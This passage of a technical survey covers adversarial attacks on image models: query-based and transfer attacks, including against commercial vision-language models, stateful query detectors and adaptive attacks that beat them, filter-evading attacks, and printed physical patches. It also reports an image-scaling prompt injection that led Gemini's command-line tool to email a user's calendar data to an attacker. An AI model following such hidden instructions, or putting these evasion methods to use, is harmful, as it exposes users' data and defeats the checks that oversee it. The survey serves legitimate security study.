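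Many products reveal less than that. If the attacker sees only the top label and its score, the target label is normally missing, so the attacker has no score to increase. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a picture that already had the target label, such as a photograph of a dog, and altered it to look more like the original image while keeping "dog" as the top label. The success rate fell slightly to 93.6%, and the median number of queries rose to 49,624.

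If the product returns a label without a score, the formula fails for another reason. A tiny change to the picture rarely changes the label, so almost every difference in the sum is zero. Ilyas and colleagues got around this by adding random noise to the picture 50 times and checking how often the label stayed the same. A picture well inside the "dog" region keeps its label more often than one near the edge, so the count can replace the missing score. Each score then takes 50 queries instead of one, and the median number of queries rose about 54-fold, to 2.7 million. The attack still succeeded on 90 of 100 photographs.

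The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), is simpler and also works from labels alone. It starts with a picture so heavily altered that the model already gets it wrong, then reduces the alteration step by step, keeping only the steps after which the model is still wrong. When scores are available, a simpler attack can also do without the gradient. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) pick a random direction from a fixed set and either add it to the picture or subtract it. Their method takes fewer than 20 lines of code, and they also tried it on Google Cloud Vision.

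Ilyas and colleagues tested their attack on Google Cloud Vision with one photograph of skiers, which they altered until the service's most confident label was "Dog", at 91%. This was difficult because the service returned a list of varying length, with scores that were not probabilities and labels drawn from an unpublished set of thousands. The researchers allowed changes of up to 26 steps out of 255, twice as many as in the laboratory. They gave no query count, but *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates about 20,000. The result shows that the attack could work on a commercial service in late 2017, but a single photograph gives no success rate to compare with the 93.6% from the laboratory.

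### What the queries cost

The cost of an attack's queries is the query count times the price per query, and the time they take is the count divided by the number of queries the service allows per second. Ilyas and colleagues report that in 2018 Clarifai, an image-recognition company whose classifiers were also a target in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, charged $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. The table applies that price to every query and assumes a limit of ten queries a second.

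| Attack | Queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 surrogates, top label changed | 2.9 per picture | under 1 cent | under 1 second |
| Surrogate trained on the target's answers | 800 in total | $1.92 | 80 seconds |
| Gradient estimate, all scores visible | 11,550 per picture | $28 | 19 minutes |
| Google Cloud Vision, skiers to dog | about 20,000 for one picture | $48 | 33 minutes |
| Gradient estimate, top score visible | 49,624 per picture | $119 | 83 minutes |
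| Gradient estimate, label only | 2.7 million per picture | $6,480 | 75 hours |

These sums would not deter anyone who stood to gain much from a single picture, unless the service returned only labels. They matter more to someone who needs many pictures. A spammer with 1,000 images would pay about $28,000 to attack them all by gradient estimation with all scores visible. Papernot and colleagues made 10,000 adversarial digits from a surrogate built with 800 queries, and could have made more at no extra cost.

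An attack would also take longer than the time column shows. The 50 queries for one gradient estimate can be sent together, but the next estimate has to wait for the answers, and a median attack with all scores visible needs about 230 estimates in a row. A service that compares each query with earlier ones may also detect thousands of nearly identical pictures long before the attack is finished.

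### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in free text, rather than choosing from a list of labels as a classifier does. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-documented recent transfer attack on commercial vision-language models. The attack is meant to make a model that is shown one picture describe a different one, called the target image.

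Li and colleagues used three versions of CLIP as surrogates. CLIP is a public model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings, so the attack changes the original picture until its embedding resembles that of the target image. They also examined why earlier attacks of this sort had failed and found that the changes were spread almost evenly over the picture, like noise. Commercial models either did not respond to the noise or described the picture as "blurry" or "abstract".

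At each of 300 steps, they cut out a random piece covering at least half the picture, enlarged it to full size, and changed it to bring its embedding closer to the target's. Because every piece has to resemble the target, the changes come to contain recognisable details. No colour value changed by more than 16 out of 255. Building the picture took no queries to the commercial models.

To decide whether an attack had worked, Li and colleagues asked the commercial model to describe both the altered picture and the target image. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions, and any rating above 0.3 counted as a success. Because that threshold is low, they also listed keywords for each target image, such as "kid, eating, cake", and checked how many of them appeared in the description of the altered picture. The results below are for 100 pictures.

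| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 16% | 3% |

The "over 90%" in the paper's subtitle therefore holds for three OpenAI models when a loose resemblance counts as success. The resemblance is not just chance, since an older attack scored 2% on GPT-4o by the same measure. An attacker trying to get a forbidden picture past a moderator may only need a description that is wrong in some way, and the first column is the best, though imperfect, guide to that threat. Getting the model to report a specific false scene requires something closer to what the last column measures.

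The result also depends on the settings. Without the ensemble of surrogates, success fell by about 40%. With changes of at most 8 steps, the attack still succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-4o, but only 5% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With at most 4 steps, the rates were 26% and 1%. Models that reason at length before answering resisted the attack no better than the others. Li and colleagues suggest this is because these models reason only in text, after the same vision component has misread the picture.

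These percentages describe early 2025, and the companies have since released several generations of newer models. The differences between companies may be more instructive. The same pictures that nearly always worked on OpenAI's models mostly failed on Anthropic's, and Li and colleagues don't explain why. OpenAI's vision components may have had more in common with CLIP. If so, a company could unintentionally gain or lose protection by changing how it trains its vision component.

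### When the service shrinks the picture

Li and colleagues used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so a service had little reason to shrink them. Ordinary photographs are much larger, and most image classifiers accept only one size. Suppose that a service reduces a picture of 1000 by 1000 pixels to 224 by 224 by nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps one pixel out of each small block and throws the others away. The model then receives

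224² / 1000² = 50,176 / 1,000,000 ≈ 5%

of the pixels. An attacker who doesn't know this and alters the whole picture loses 95% of the changes before the model sees anything.

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured how much preprocessing weakens attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. Their attacker saw only labels and had a limited number of queries. They scored each attack by the Euclidean length of its final change to the image (the square root of the sum of all squared changes), where shorter is better for the attacker. A standard attack called HopSkipJump achieved a length of 3.6 against the bare model, but 16.5 when nearest-neighbour resizing was first applied to 1024 by 1024 pixel images. In the worst case they highlight, preprocessing increased a standard attack's length from 3.7 to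 28.5, more than sevenfold. Tuning the attacks and running them for longer did not eliminate the difference, so the loss cannot be expressed as a fixed number of extra queries.

Geometry explains the figure for nearest-neighbour resizing. A 1024 by 1024 picture has about 21 pixels for each one the model receives. If the attacker changes all 21 equally, the length of the change grows by a factor of √21, or about 4.6, which matches 16.5 divided by 3.6. The average change per pixel stays the same, but it covers a larger picture. A person might not find the alteration any more noticeable, so this form of resizing may protect a service less than the factor suggests. Methods that blend neighbouring pixels should hinder the attacker more, because random changes to neighbours partly cancel out.

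An attacker who knows the preprocessing can avoid nearly all of this loss. A picture that already measures 224 by 224 passes through the resizing unchanged. So Sitawarin and colleagues shrink the picture themselves, run an ordinary attack on the small version, and then work out how to alter the large one. Common resizing methods make each new pixel a weighted sum of old ones, so a matrix M can describe the whole operation. If x is the large original, s its small version and s′ the adversarial small version, the smallest change that gives the right result is

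x′ = x + M⁺(s′ − s),

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M. For nearest-neighbour resizing this simply copies each changed pixel back to the place it came from and leaves the rest of the large picture alone.

The same approach works for cropping. When the system cropped pictures from 256 by 256 to 224 by 224, the unaware attack reached a length of 4.2 and the aware one 3.6, the same as with no preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues report that aware attacks did as well as attacks on the bare model across the preprocessing steps they studied. The attacker must first find out what the preprocessing is, but that often takes only a few hundred queries, about a dollar's worth at Clarifai's old price, and the attacker can reuse the result for every later picture. Even the least efficient aware attack beat every unaware one, so accounting for the preprocessing mattered more than the choice of attack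 algorithm. In these tests, the researchers added the preprocessing to a public model themselves. The preprocessing in a product that chains several unusual operations could well be harder to work out.

Rounding is a less obvious obstacle. Common image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and Sitawarin and colleagues note that earlier query attacks ignored this. Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001 in their laboratory experiments, about a quarter of one step on that scale. If an attacker added noise of that size to an ordinary photograph and saved it as a normal file, about 95% of the colour values would round back to their original values, leaving the formula little to average. The attacker can use larger noise, but the estimate will be less accurate. Someone who runs the published code unchanged might mistake a failure caused by rounding for evidence that the service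 is robust.

A service can also deliberately make its preprocessing unpredictable. Sitawarin and colleagues cite work from 2021 and 2022 in which adding a small amount of random noise to each input hindered every label-only attack then known. The noise makes the labels of pictures near the boundary inconsistent, and those labels are the attacker's only information. The noise should be much less effective against a picture built entirely on surrogates, which doesn't rely on the service's answers.

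### Pictures that change when they shrink

Resizing can also expose a service to an image-scaling attack. If the service keeps only 5% of the pixels, an attacker can replace just those. A person who opens the file sees the original picture with, at most, some faint speckle, but the model receives a different picture made up entirely of the replaced pixels. A more robust model doesn't prevent the attack, because the model correctly identifies the picture it receives.

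Smoother methods of resizing have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Bicubic interpolation, for example, computes each new pixel from 16 old ones but gives some of them much more weight than others, so the attacker changes mainly those. Averaging every pixel in a block equally would make the changes harder to hide, since the attacker would have to change the whole block to turn it from black to white.

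*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* combines this weakness with ordinary label-only queries, so that one attack exploits both the resizing and the model. Most existing defences against image-scaling attacks failed against the combination. They were designed only to stop resizing from turning a picture into a completely different one, and an attacker who also exploits the model's errors needs a smaller change.

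For years, image-scaling attacks were mainly a problem for older vision systems that required a fixed input size. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that they also affect AI assistants. The company made pictures that looked harmless at full size but showed readable instructions once the product had shrunk them. The assistant followed these instructions, which makes the attack a prompt injection that the user cannot see. It worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, website and programming interface, on Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant, and on Genspark, an AI product from another company. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture while the model received the small one.

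In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool such a picture, and the tool sent data from the user's calendar to an attacker's email address. Besides the resizing, this required a connection to outside services that approved every action without asking the user, which it did by default. A user who had to confirm each action might have stopped it.

Trail of Bits had to tailor its images to each product because resizing methods differ between products, and even the same method differs between software libraries. The team first sent test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and identified each product's method from the distortions. The company calls the weakness widespread but gives no success rates, and five of the six products it names belong to Google. The demonstrations are good evidence that the attack worked on those products in August 2025, but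 weak evidence about assistants in general.

Trail of Bits's simplest recommendation is to stop shrinking pictures and limit the size of uploads instead. If a product must shrink them, it should show the user the version that the model will receive. The company advises against just switching to a resizing method that seems safer, because attackers are not limited to the methods it studied. It considers the strongest defence to be a rule that text in a picture can never start a sensitive action without the user's explicit consent, which would also stop instructions hidden in other ways. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a Black Hat Europe talk on the same work, extended the idea behind the attack to audio processing and to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

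## Detecting an attack from its queries

An attacker who uses a service's answers to alter a picture step by step has to send many near-copies of it. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive queries in attacks on an ImageNet model were 20 to 380 times closer together than two ordinary photographs. A defence can use this similarity only if it compares each query with earlier ones, as stateful detection does.

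### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a defence that keeps a history of pictures for each account. When a new picture x arrives, a small neural network E turns it into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained E to give similar lists to a picture and to a rotated, shifted or brightened copy of it. Comparing the pixels directly would be easier to evade, since a slight shift changes most of them. The system then finds the 50 stored pictures closest to x and averages their distances:

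D(x) = (1/50) · [‖E(x) − E(x₁)‖ + … + ‖E(x) − E(x₅₀)‖].

If D(x) is below a threshold, the system flags the query, closes the account and clears its history. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if someone sent them all in random order.

Chen and colleagues tested two attacks that used only the labels the model returned and tried to produce a particular wrong label. The Boundary Attack took an average of 14,720 queries per picture and triggered 288 detections. The gradient-estimation attack of Ilyas and colleagues took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a system that needs 50 earlier pictures before each detection. Both attacks still succeeded every time, because the experiment let the attacker continue after each detection, as if from a new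 account. An attacker using the Boundary Attack would therefore need 288 accounts per adversarial picture. When Chen and colleagues trained another network to disguise the queries, the number of accounts needed fell to 97 and the success rate fell to 76%.

More efficient attacks have since needed far fewer accounts. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, ran two newer attacks, Square and SurFree, against the same defence. Square needed two accounts and SurFree three. Both attacks had an easier task because any wrong label counted as a success, but having to open two or three accounts would deter few attackers.

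Blacklight, the defence that Li, Shan and colleagues built, compares each query with those from all accounts, so opening new accounts doesn't help an attacker. It rejects suspicious queries instead of closing the account. To search a large history quickly, it reduces each picture to a fingerprint of 50 numbers. It first rounds the colour values in steps of 50 and lays them out in one long row. It then combines every run of 20 neighbouring values with a secret number and puts the result through a one-way hash function, which produces a number that nobody can turn back into the original values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, which give 3,053 overlapping runs. Blacklight keeps the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the fingerprint and rejects the query if more than 25 of them match any one stored fingerprint.

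If an attacker changes a colour value from 110 to 113, the rounding removes the change. A change large enough to survive the rounding affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it touches

50 × 20 / 3,053 ≈ 0.33

of the 50 hashes. Near-copies therefore have almost the same fingerprint, while unrelated pictures share very little.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image datasets against five attacks and detected all of them. On ImageNet it flagged between 95% and 99.9% of the attack queries. It first flagged each attack within seven queries, except for the Boundary Attack, which took 48. When Blacklight rejected the flagged queries, no attack finished within 100,000 queries. An attacker who waited for Blacklight to clear its history each day would have needed about three years to complete the fastest attack. False alarms stayed below 0.1% on the test pictures.

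On CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged between 69% and 99.6% of attack queries, while the older defence flagged less than 2%. Part of this gap comes from the older defence's design. It clears its history after every detection and then needs 50 more queries before it can flag another, so it can flag at most one query in 51.

### Attackers who adapt

These results come from attackers who either ignored the defence or disguised their queries in fairly simple ways. Feng and colleagues modified six existing attacks to adapt to a stateful defence while it was running, without knowing which defence it was. Against each of the four defences in the study, including the two above, at least one modified attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. The table shows the modified attacks' success rates against Blacklight on 100 ImageNet photographs, where the unmodified versions all scored 0%.

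| Attack | Attacker sees | Wrong label sought | Success | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation | Scores | A particular one | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | Scores | Any | 84% | 173 |
| SurFree | Label only | Any | 93% | 1,006 |
| HopSkipJump | Label only | A particular one | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA | Label only | A particular one | 50% | 37,924 |
| Boundary Attack | Label only | Any | 38% | 4,262 |

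At commercial prices, the extra queries cost from less than $1 to about $18 per picture. Blacklight still stopped half of the attempts by attackers who saw only labels and wanted a particular wrong label, so it gives some protection to a service that hides its scores but very little to one that shows them.

Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter, so that less similar pictures also counted as matches. False alarms on about a million small photographs rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, argue that all such defences face a trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false alarms, and derive upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of them.

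*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports a label-only attack that Blacklight never detected at its published ImageNet settings.

The most promising recent defence examines the model's scores as well as the similarity of the queries. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores for an attack should follow a pattern over time. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, first group similar queries, using a looser standard of similarity than earlier defences could use, and then discard the groups whose scores show no such pattern. In their tests this caught up to 100% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier defence. They also report that it withstands the adaptive attacks of Feng and colleagues.

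One reason for caution is that Li, Shan and colleagues also tested Blacklight against attackers who knew about it, and it looked robust until Feng and colleagues tried a better attack. Another is that Lee and colleagues assume that the scores for harmless, similar pictures don't depend on each other over time. That may not hold for a security camera, where the scores could drift as the light changes or somebody walks past.

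### Mostly false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low, but most flags will still be wrong if attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives ten million queries a day and 1,000 of them are malicious. The detector catches 90% of the malicious queries, which is 900, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, which is about 10,000. The share of flags that are correct is then

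900 / (900 + 10,000) ≈ 8%.

At the 0.2% that Feng and colleagues measured for Blacklight, it would be about 4%.

A service that closed an account at the first flag would therefore act on about 11 false alarms for every malicious query it caught. Rejecting only the flagged query does much less harm, since honest users lose one query in a thousand, and this is one reason Li, Shan and colleagues chose it. But rejection stops an attack only if the detector catches nearly all of the attack's queries, which it fails to do against adaptive attackers.

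If human reviewers spend one minute on each flag, checking 10,900 flags takes about 182 hours and requires 23 people working eight-hour days. The 900 malicious queries they are looking for may all belong to one attack. A reviewer who sees a single altered picture without the near-copies that came before it may also not notice anything wrong.

A service would wrongly act against far fewer honest users if it counted flags per account. Suppose 100,000 honest users send 100 queries a day each, and the service acts only when an account collects five flags in a day. If false alarms are independent, an honest user has about a 7 in 100 million chance of reaching five flags on a given day, so the service would wrongly act against two or three users a year. An attacker who sends every query from one account would reach five flags after about six queries.

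False alarms are concentrated among customers who send similar pictures for honest reasons, such as a company that uploads stills from a security camera. These customers could collect hundreds of flags every day. The published rates are a poor guide to how many false alarms they would get, because researchers mostly measured false alarms on collections of unrelated photographs. A company considering such a detector should test it on its own traffic first. An attacker can also spread the queries across several accounts. If the attack draws 900 flags and the limit is five per account, dividing the queries evenly among 225 accounts would keep each account at about four.

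Lee and colleagues report a 6% false-positive rate, which appears to apply to whole sequences of queries, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.1% of single queries. But at 6%, a service that checked 10,000 harmless sequences a day would still wrongly flag 600 of them.

### When a flagged query costs more

A filter for banned content, such as pornography on a social network, can also flag a query because of what the picture shows. It needs no history to do this, and the attacker pays for the flag if the company restricts or closes accounts that upload banned material. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should count these flags separately. If an attack sends Q queries in total and the filter flags F of them, its cost is

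c₁ · Q + c₂ · F,

where c₁ is the cost of sending any query and c₂ is the extra cost of a flagged one. Research papers usually report only Q, which amounts to setting c₂ to zero.

For a social network, c₂ may be enormous in comparison. Debenedetti and colleagues note that Facebook let users put 1,000 photos in an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations. From such policies, they estimate that one flagged query hurts an attacker as much as 1,000 to 10,000 accepted ones. The attacks they examined did badly by this standard because the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of their queries.

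Counting flags did not change the ranking of these existing attacks, because those that sent fewer queries also collected fewer flags. The order changed once Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks specifically to avoid flags. Many attacks repeatedly search along a line between an accepted picture and a flagged one for the point where the filter's answer changes. Suppose there are 1,000 possible points. Halving the interval each time takes about 10 queries, of which about 5 get flagged. Starting at the accepted end and moving one point at a time takes about 500 queries on average, but only the last one gets flagged. The slow search is cheaper when

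500c₁ + c₂ < 10c₁ + 5c₂,

that is, when c₂ is more than about 122 times c₁.

Researchers tested two attacks on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures and changing pixel values by up to 32 on a 255-point scale, which a person would notice. The RayS attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. A version modified to trigger fewer flags needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged. RayS uses fewer queries in total, but the modified attack costs less once the extra cost of a flagged query (c₂) is about as large as the base cost of every query (c₁). Under a rule like Facebook's, with seven violations per account, RayS would use up 25 accounts and the modified attack 12. These account numbers are projections, because the detector charged the same for every query and closed no accounts.

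Avoiding flags does not always help an attacker. For attacks that minimise the Euclidean length of the change, the version with the fewest flags sent roughly 340 fewer flagged queries per ImageNet picture but over a million more accepted ones. Those accepted queries are all near-copies, which stateful detection looks for. Debenedetti and colleagues left such detection out of their analysis, but a company that combined it with monitoring for flagged queries would be harder to attack, since avoiding one defence tends to set off the other.

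An outsider can rarely tell whether a product has either defence. Debenedetti and colleagues note that social networks and app stores publish few details of their filtering. The tests of stateful detection described here ran on models that the researchers controlled, so they don't show how often deployed services would catch an attack.

### Attacks that send few queries or none

Stateful detection can't notice an attack run entirely on surrogate models, like the one on vision-language models described earlier, because the service receives no near-copies before the finished picture. The attack that searches over 20 surrogates does query the target, but it averages only 2.9 queries per picture, so it would finish long before the 51st query, when the defence of Chen and colleagues can first respond.

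Chen and colleagues therefore recommend combining their detector with a model trained on adversarial examples built on several other models. On CIFAR-10, this training cut the success rates of two transfer attacks from 74% and 59% to 14% and 16%. The trained model also got 14.6% of unaltered pictures wrong, so the attacks hardly raised its error rate. The ordinary model got only 7.8% of unaltered pictures wrong, so with this training the company's model would make nearly twice as many mistakes on honest customers' pictures.

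Most physical attacks also leave no queries to detect, because the target's camera captures only the finished patch. An attacker who can buy the product, such as a car, can test the patch on their own copy as often as they like. The manufacturer would learn of those tests only if the product sent back its camera images.

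## Making a printed patch work in front of a camera

A patch may escape query monitoring, but it is useful only if it still fools the model after the printer, the light, the distance and the camera have changed the image the attacker computed.

### From the screen to the photograph

A printer can produce only some of the colours a screen can show, and it gets even those slightly wrong. Small differences between neighbouring colours, which many adversarial examples depend on, can disappear on paper.

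A camera captures less of a printed patch's detail from farther away. If a patch 40 cm wide is 40 pixels wide in the image, each pixel averages a square of about 1 cm, so stripes much finer than that turn into a flat colour. At half the distance, the patch is 80 pixels wide and some of the stripes reappear. The model in a car approaching a sign therefore receives a slightly different pattern in every frame. A slanted view also squeezes the pattern, sun and shade change its brightness, and the camera adds blur, noise and compression. The attacker also can't alter the background, which digital attacks usually change along with the object.

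Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how often an ordinary attack still works after the altered picture is printed and photographed. They altered photographs to fool Inception v3, whose parameters they had, changing no colour value by more than 16 steps out of 255. They printed the pictures on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, indoors and roughly straight on. Each test used 102 pictures. The last column below gives what they call the destruction rate. This is the share of pictures the model classified correctly after printing and photographing, out of the altered pictures that had fooled it as files.

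| Attack | Correct on files | Correct on photographs | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps, any wrong label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Many small steps, least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The attack that worked best on image files worked worst after the images were printed and photographed, in a test where the model got only 71% of the unaltered photographs right. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many small steps produce finer changes, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. When they used only pictures that had fooled the model with high confidence, the destruction rate of the second attack rose from 40.4% to 60.0%, so the patches that work best on a screen may be poor choices for printing.

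In the test, codes in the corners of each sheet let the software straighten and crop every picture. This made the attack easier by removing most of the effect of angle and distance.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) found that printing destroyed the changes made by standard attacks, including the single-step kind that had survived so well in 2016. The test used 113 iPhone 13 Pro photographs of six printed images, and the model labelled the photographed images correctly. The researchers then computed the attack's loss from the model's output on the photographed print instead of on the file. Accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases, although the same images worked poorly as attacks when the model was given the files directly. Six images is a very small sample, but the result suggests that printing mainly stops attacks that don't account for it.

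### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the method that most later physical attacks build on, expectation over transformation. The attacker first chooses a collection T of changes that the camera and surroundings might make, such as rotation, rescaling, darkening and noise. The attacker then looks for an altered object x′ that does well on average over T:

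maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))].

Here t is a change drawn at random from T, and E is the average over such draws. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label y after the change. The distance d measures how different the altered and original objects look under the same change, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

An invented example shows why the average matters. Pattern A produces the wrong label with probability 0.99 at one distance but only 0.05 at two others. Pattern B produces it with probability 0.8 at all three. The average logarithm of these probabilities is about −2.0 for A and −0.22 for B, so the method selects B, although A works better in a photograph taken at the first distance.

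The attacker can't average over every possible view, so at each step they sample a new batch of views, compute the gradient for each, and adjust the pattern in the average direction. Attacking several surrogate models together uses the same idea, with models in place of views. The method also works for solid objects. Once the pose is fixed, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of the object's surface colours plus a constant, so the attacker can easily calculate how changing the surface changes the picture.

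Attackers often add two terms to deal with the printer and the loss of detail. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, minimised

L = α · L_print + β · L_smooth + L_obj,

where α and β are weights and L_obj is the detector's highest score for the presence of an object. The first term adds up, over all pixels p of the patch, the distance to the nearest colour c that the printer can produce:

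L_print = Σ min |p − c|.

A patch made entirely of printable colours scores zero. The second term compares each pixel with its neighbours below and to the right:

L_smooth = Σ √[(p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²].

The difference between neighbouring pixels is small for a patch with broad areas of similar colour, which a distant camera can still pick up, and large for one that looks like static.

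Athalye and colleagues tested their method on Inception v3, with full access to its parameters. Over 200 simulated objects, the model gave the chosen wrong label in 83.4% of random views on average. They then 3D-printed two of the objects in colour, a turtle and a baseball, and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The model classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs, as another wrong object in 16%, and as a turtle in 2%. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59% and as a baseball in 10%. It always classified unaltered prints of both correctly. The results show that one fixed pattern can fool a model from many directions, which other researchers doubted at the time, but two objects are too few to establish a general success rate.

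### The dispute over stop signs

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that movement makes the threat to cars small. A pattern tuned to one distance fails at others, so an approaching car would recognise the sign in most frames, and a majority vote over the frames would give the right answer.

Researchers tested altered stop signs on YOLO, an object detector. Unlike a classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, a detector has to find each object, draw a box around it and label the box. The researchers printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them. When the signs were altered with a many-step attack, YOLO found them 45% as often as clean signs at 0.5 metres and 96% as often at 1.5 metres. The researchers also drove towards larger printed signs with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely got the altered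 signs wrong, and in the one case they describe, it detected a sports ball for two frames.

These tests covered only attacks that ignored viewpoint, so they couldn't show how well an attack designed for changing viewpoints would work. Lu and colleagues also admit that their method of attacking YOLO wasted effort on irrelevant outputs. At 1.5 metres, YOLO found only 28% of the clean signs, which left little for an attack to hide. One of their attacks even worked better at a greater distance. For signs altered in a single step to fool a sign classifier, detection fell from 70% of the clean rate at 0.5 metres to 23% at 1.5 metres. The researchers attribute this to a coarser pattern that was more visible from further away.

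In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) did plan for viewpoint. They optimised the pattern over simulated changes and also over real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, because simulations can miss physical effects. A mask confined the pattern to the sign. To decide where to put stickers, they first computed an attack over the whole sign, with a penalty for changing many pixels, and then recomputed it for only the areas where the changes were concentrated. The black and white stickers looked like graffiti or street art, which drivers are used to ignoring.

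The researchers attacked two sign classifiers they had built themselves, one for American signs and one for mostly German ones. They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The American classifier misclassified the sign with art-like stickers as a 45 mph speed limit from all 15 positions, and did the same for the sign with graffiti-like stickers from 10. The researchers also drove at up to 20 mph towards the sign with art-like stickers while filming it with a phone, and the attack worked in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

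In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied to the Eykholt group in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the group's own pictures and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues objected that the group had cropped each picture to the sign and resized it before classification, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes fit loosely, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box. They also saw little practical use for a classifier that needs someone else to find the sign first.

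The objection about cropping was partly right. When Eykholt and colleagues replaced their careful crops with partly random ones, the American classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time, though it gave a wrong label of some kind 90% of the time. But the group had computed its stickers against two small classifiers, so the detector test measured only whether those stickers also fooled detectors they weren't designed for, not whether an attack aimed at a detector would fail.

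By December 2017, both sides had reported fooling object detectors with physical objects. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry fooled YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and their physical objects also worked, although they needed large changes. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), the Eykholt group reported fooling YOLO with a printed sign and with stickers.

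The attack can still work when the viewpoint changes, but it becomes more conspicuous. Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern generally needs a larger change to work across more kinds of view. The tiny perturbation limit (ε) used in studies of digital attacks therefore understates what someone would have to stick on a sign, and a driver or maintenance crew is more likely to notice the larger change.

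### One patch for many scenes

The stop-sign attacks were computed for a particular object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a sticker that would work in any scene, so they averaged over background pictures x and locations l as well as changes t:

maximise E[log P(y | A(p, x, l, t))],

where A places the changed patch p on the picture. The result does not try to hide. It is so striking to the model that it outweighs everything else in the picture. In their demonstration, a classifier called VGG16 identified a photograph of a banana on a table with 97% confidence, and called the scene a toaster with 99% confidence once they had put the sticker beside the banana.

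An attacker could print such a patch without knowing anything about the scene, which makes it easy to share. Knowing the model still helped a lot. When Brown and colleagues tried the printed patch on Demitasse, an image-recognition app they had not designed it for, it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They had left out the printability term, which may partly explain why the effect was weak. Both physical tests were demonstrations, without success rates.

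Thys and colleagues attacked the detection of people, who vary far more in appearance than stop signs do. An intruder could print their patch, which is about 40 cm square, on cardboard and hold it in front of the body. To make the patch, they repeatedly pasted it onto many photographs of people, randomly varying its size, brightness and rotation, and adjusted it to lower YOLOv2's highest object score.

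With the finished patch pasted onto new photographs, the detector found 26.46% of the people it had found without a patch. With a patch of random noise, it found 87.14%, so covering part of the body accounts for about 13 percentage points of the loss and the computed pattern for another 61. The patch often failed when it was off-centre, and it did not work well against another detector, Faster R-CNN. The evidence for the printed version is video footage in which it "seems to work quite well". An intruder would have to hold the cardboard patch in the right place and know which detector the camera uses.

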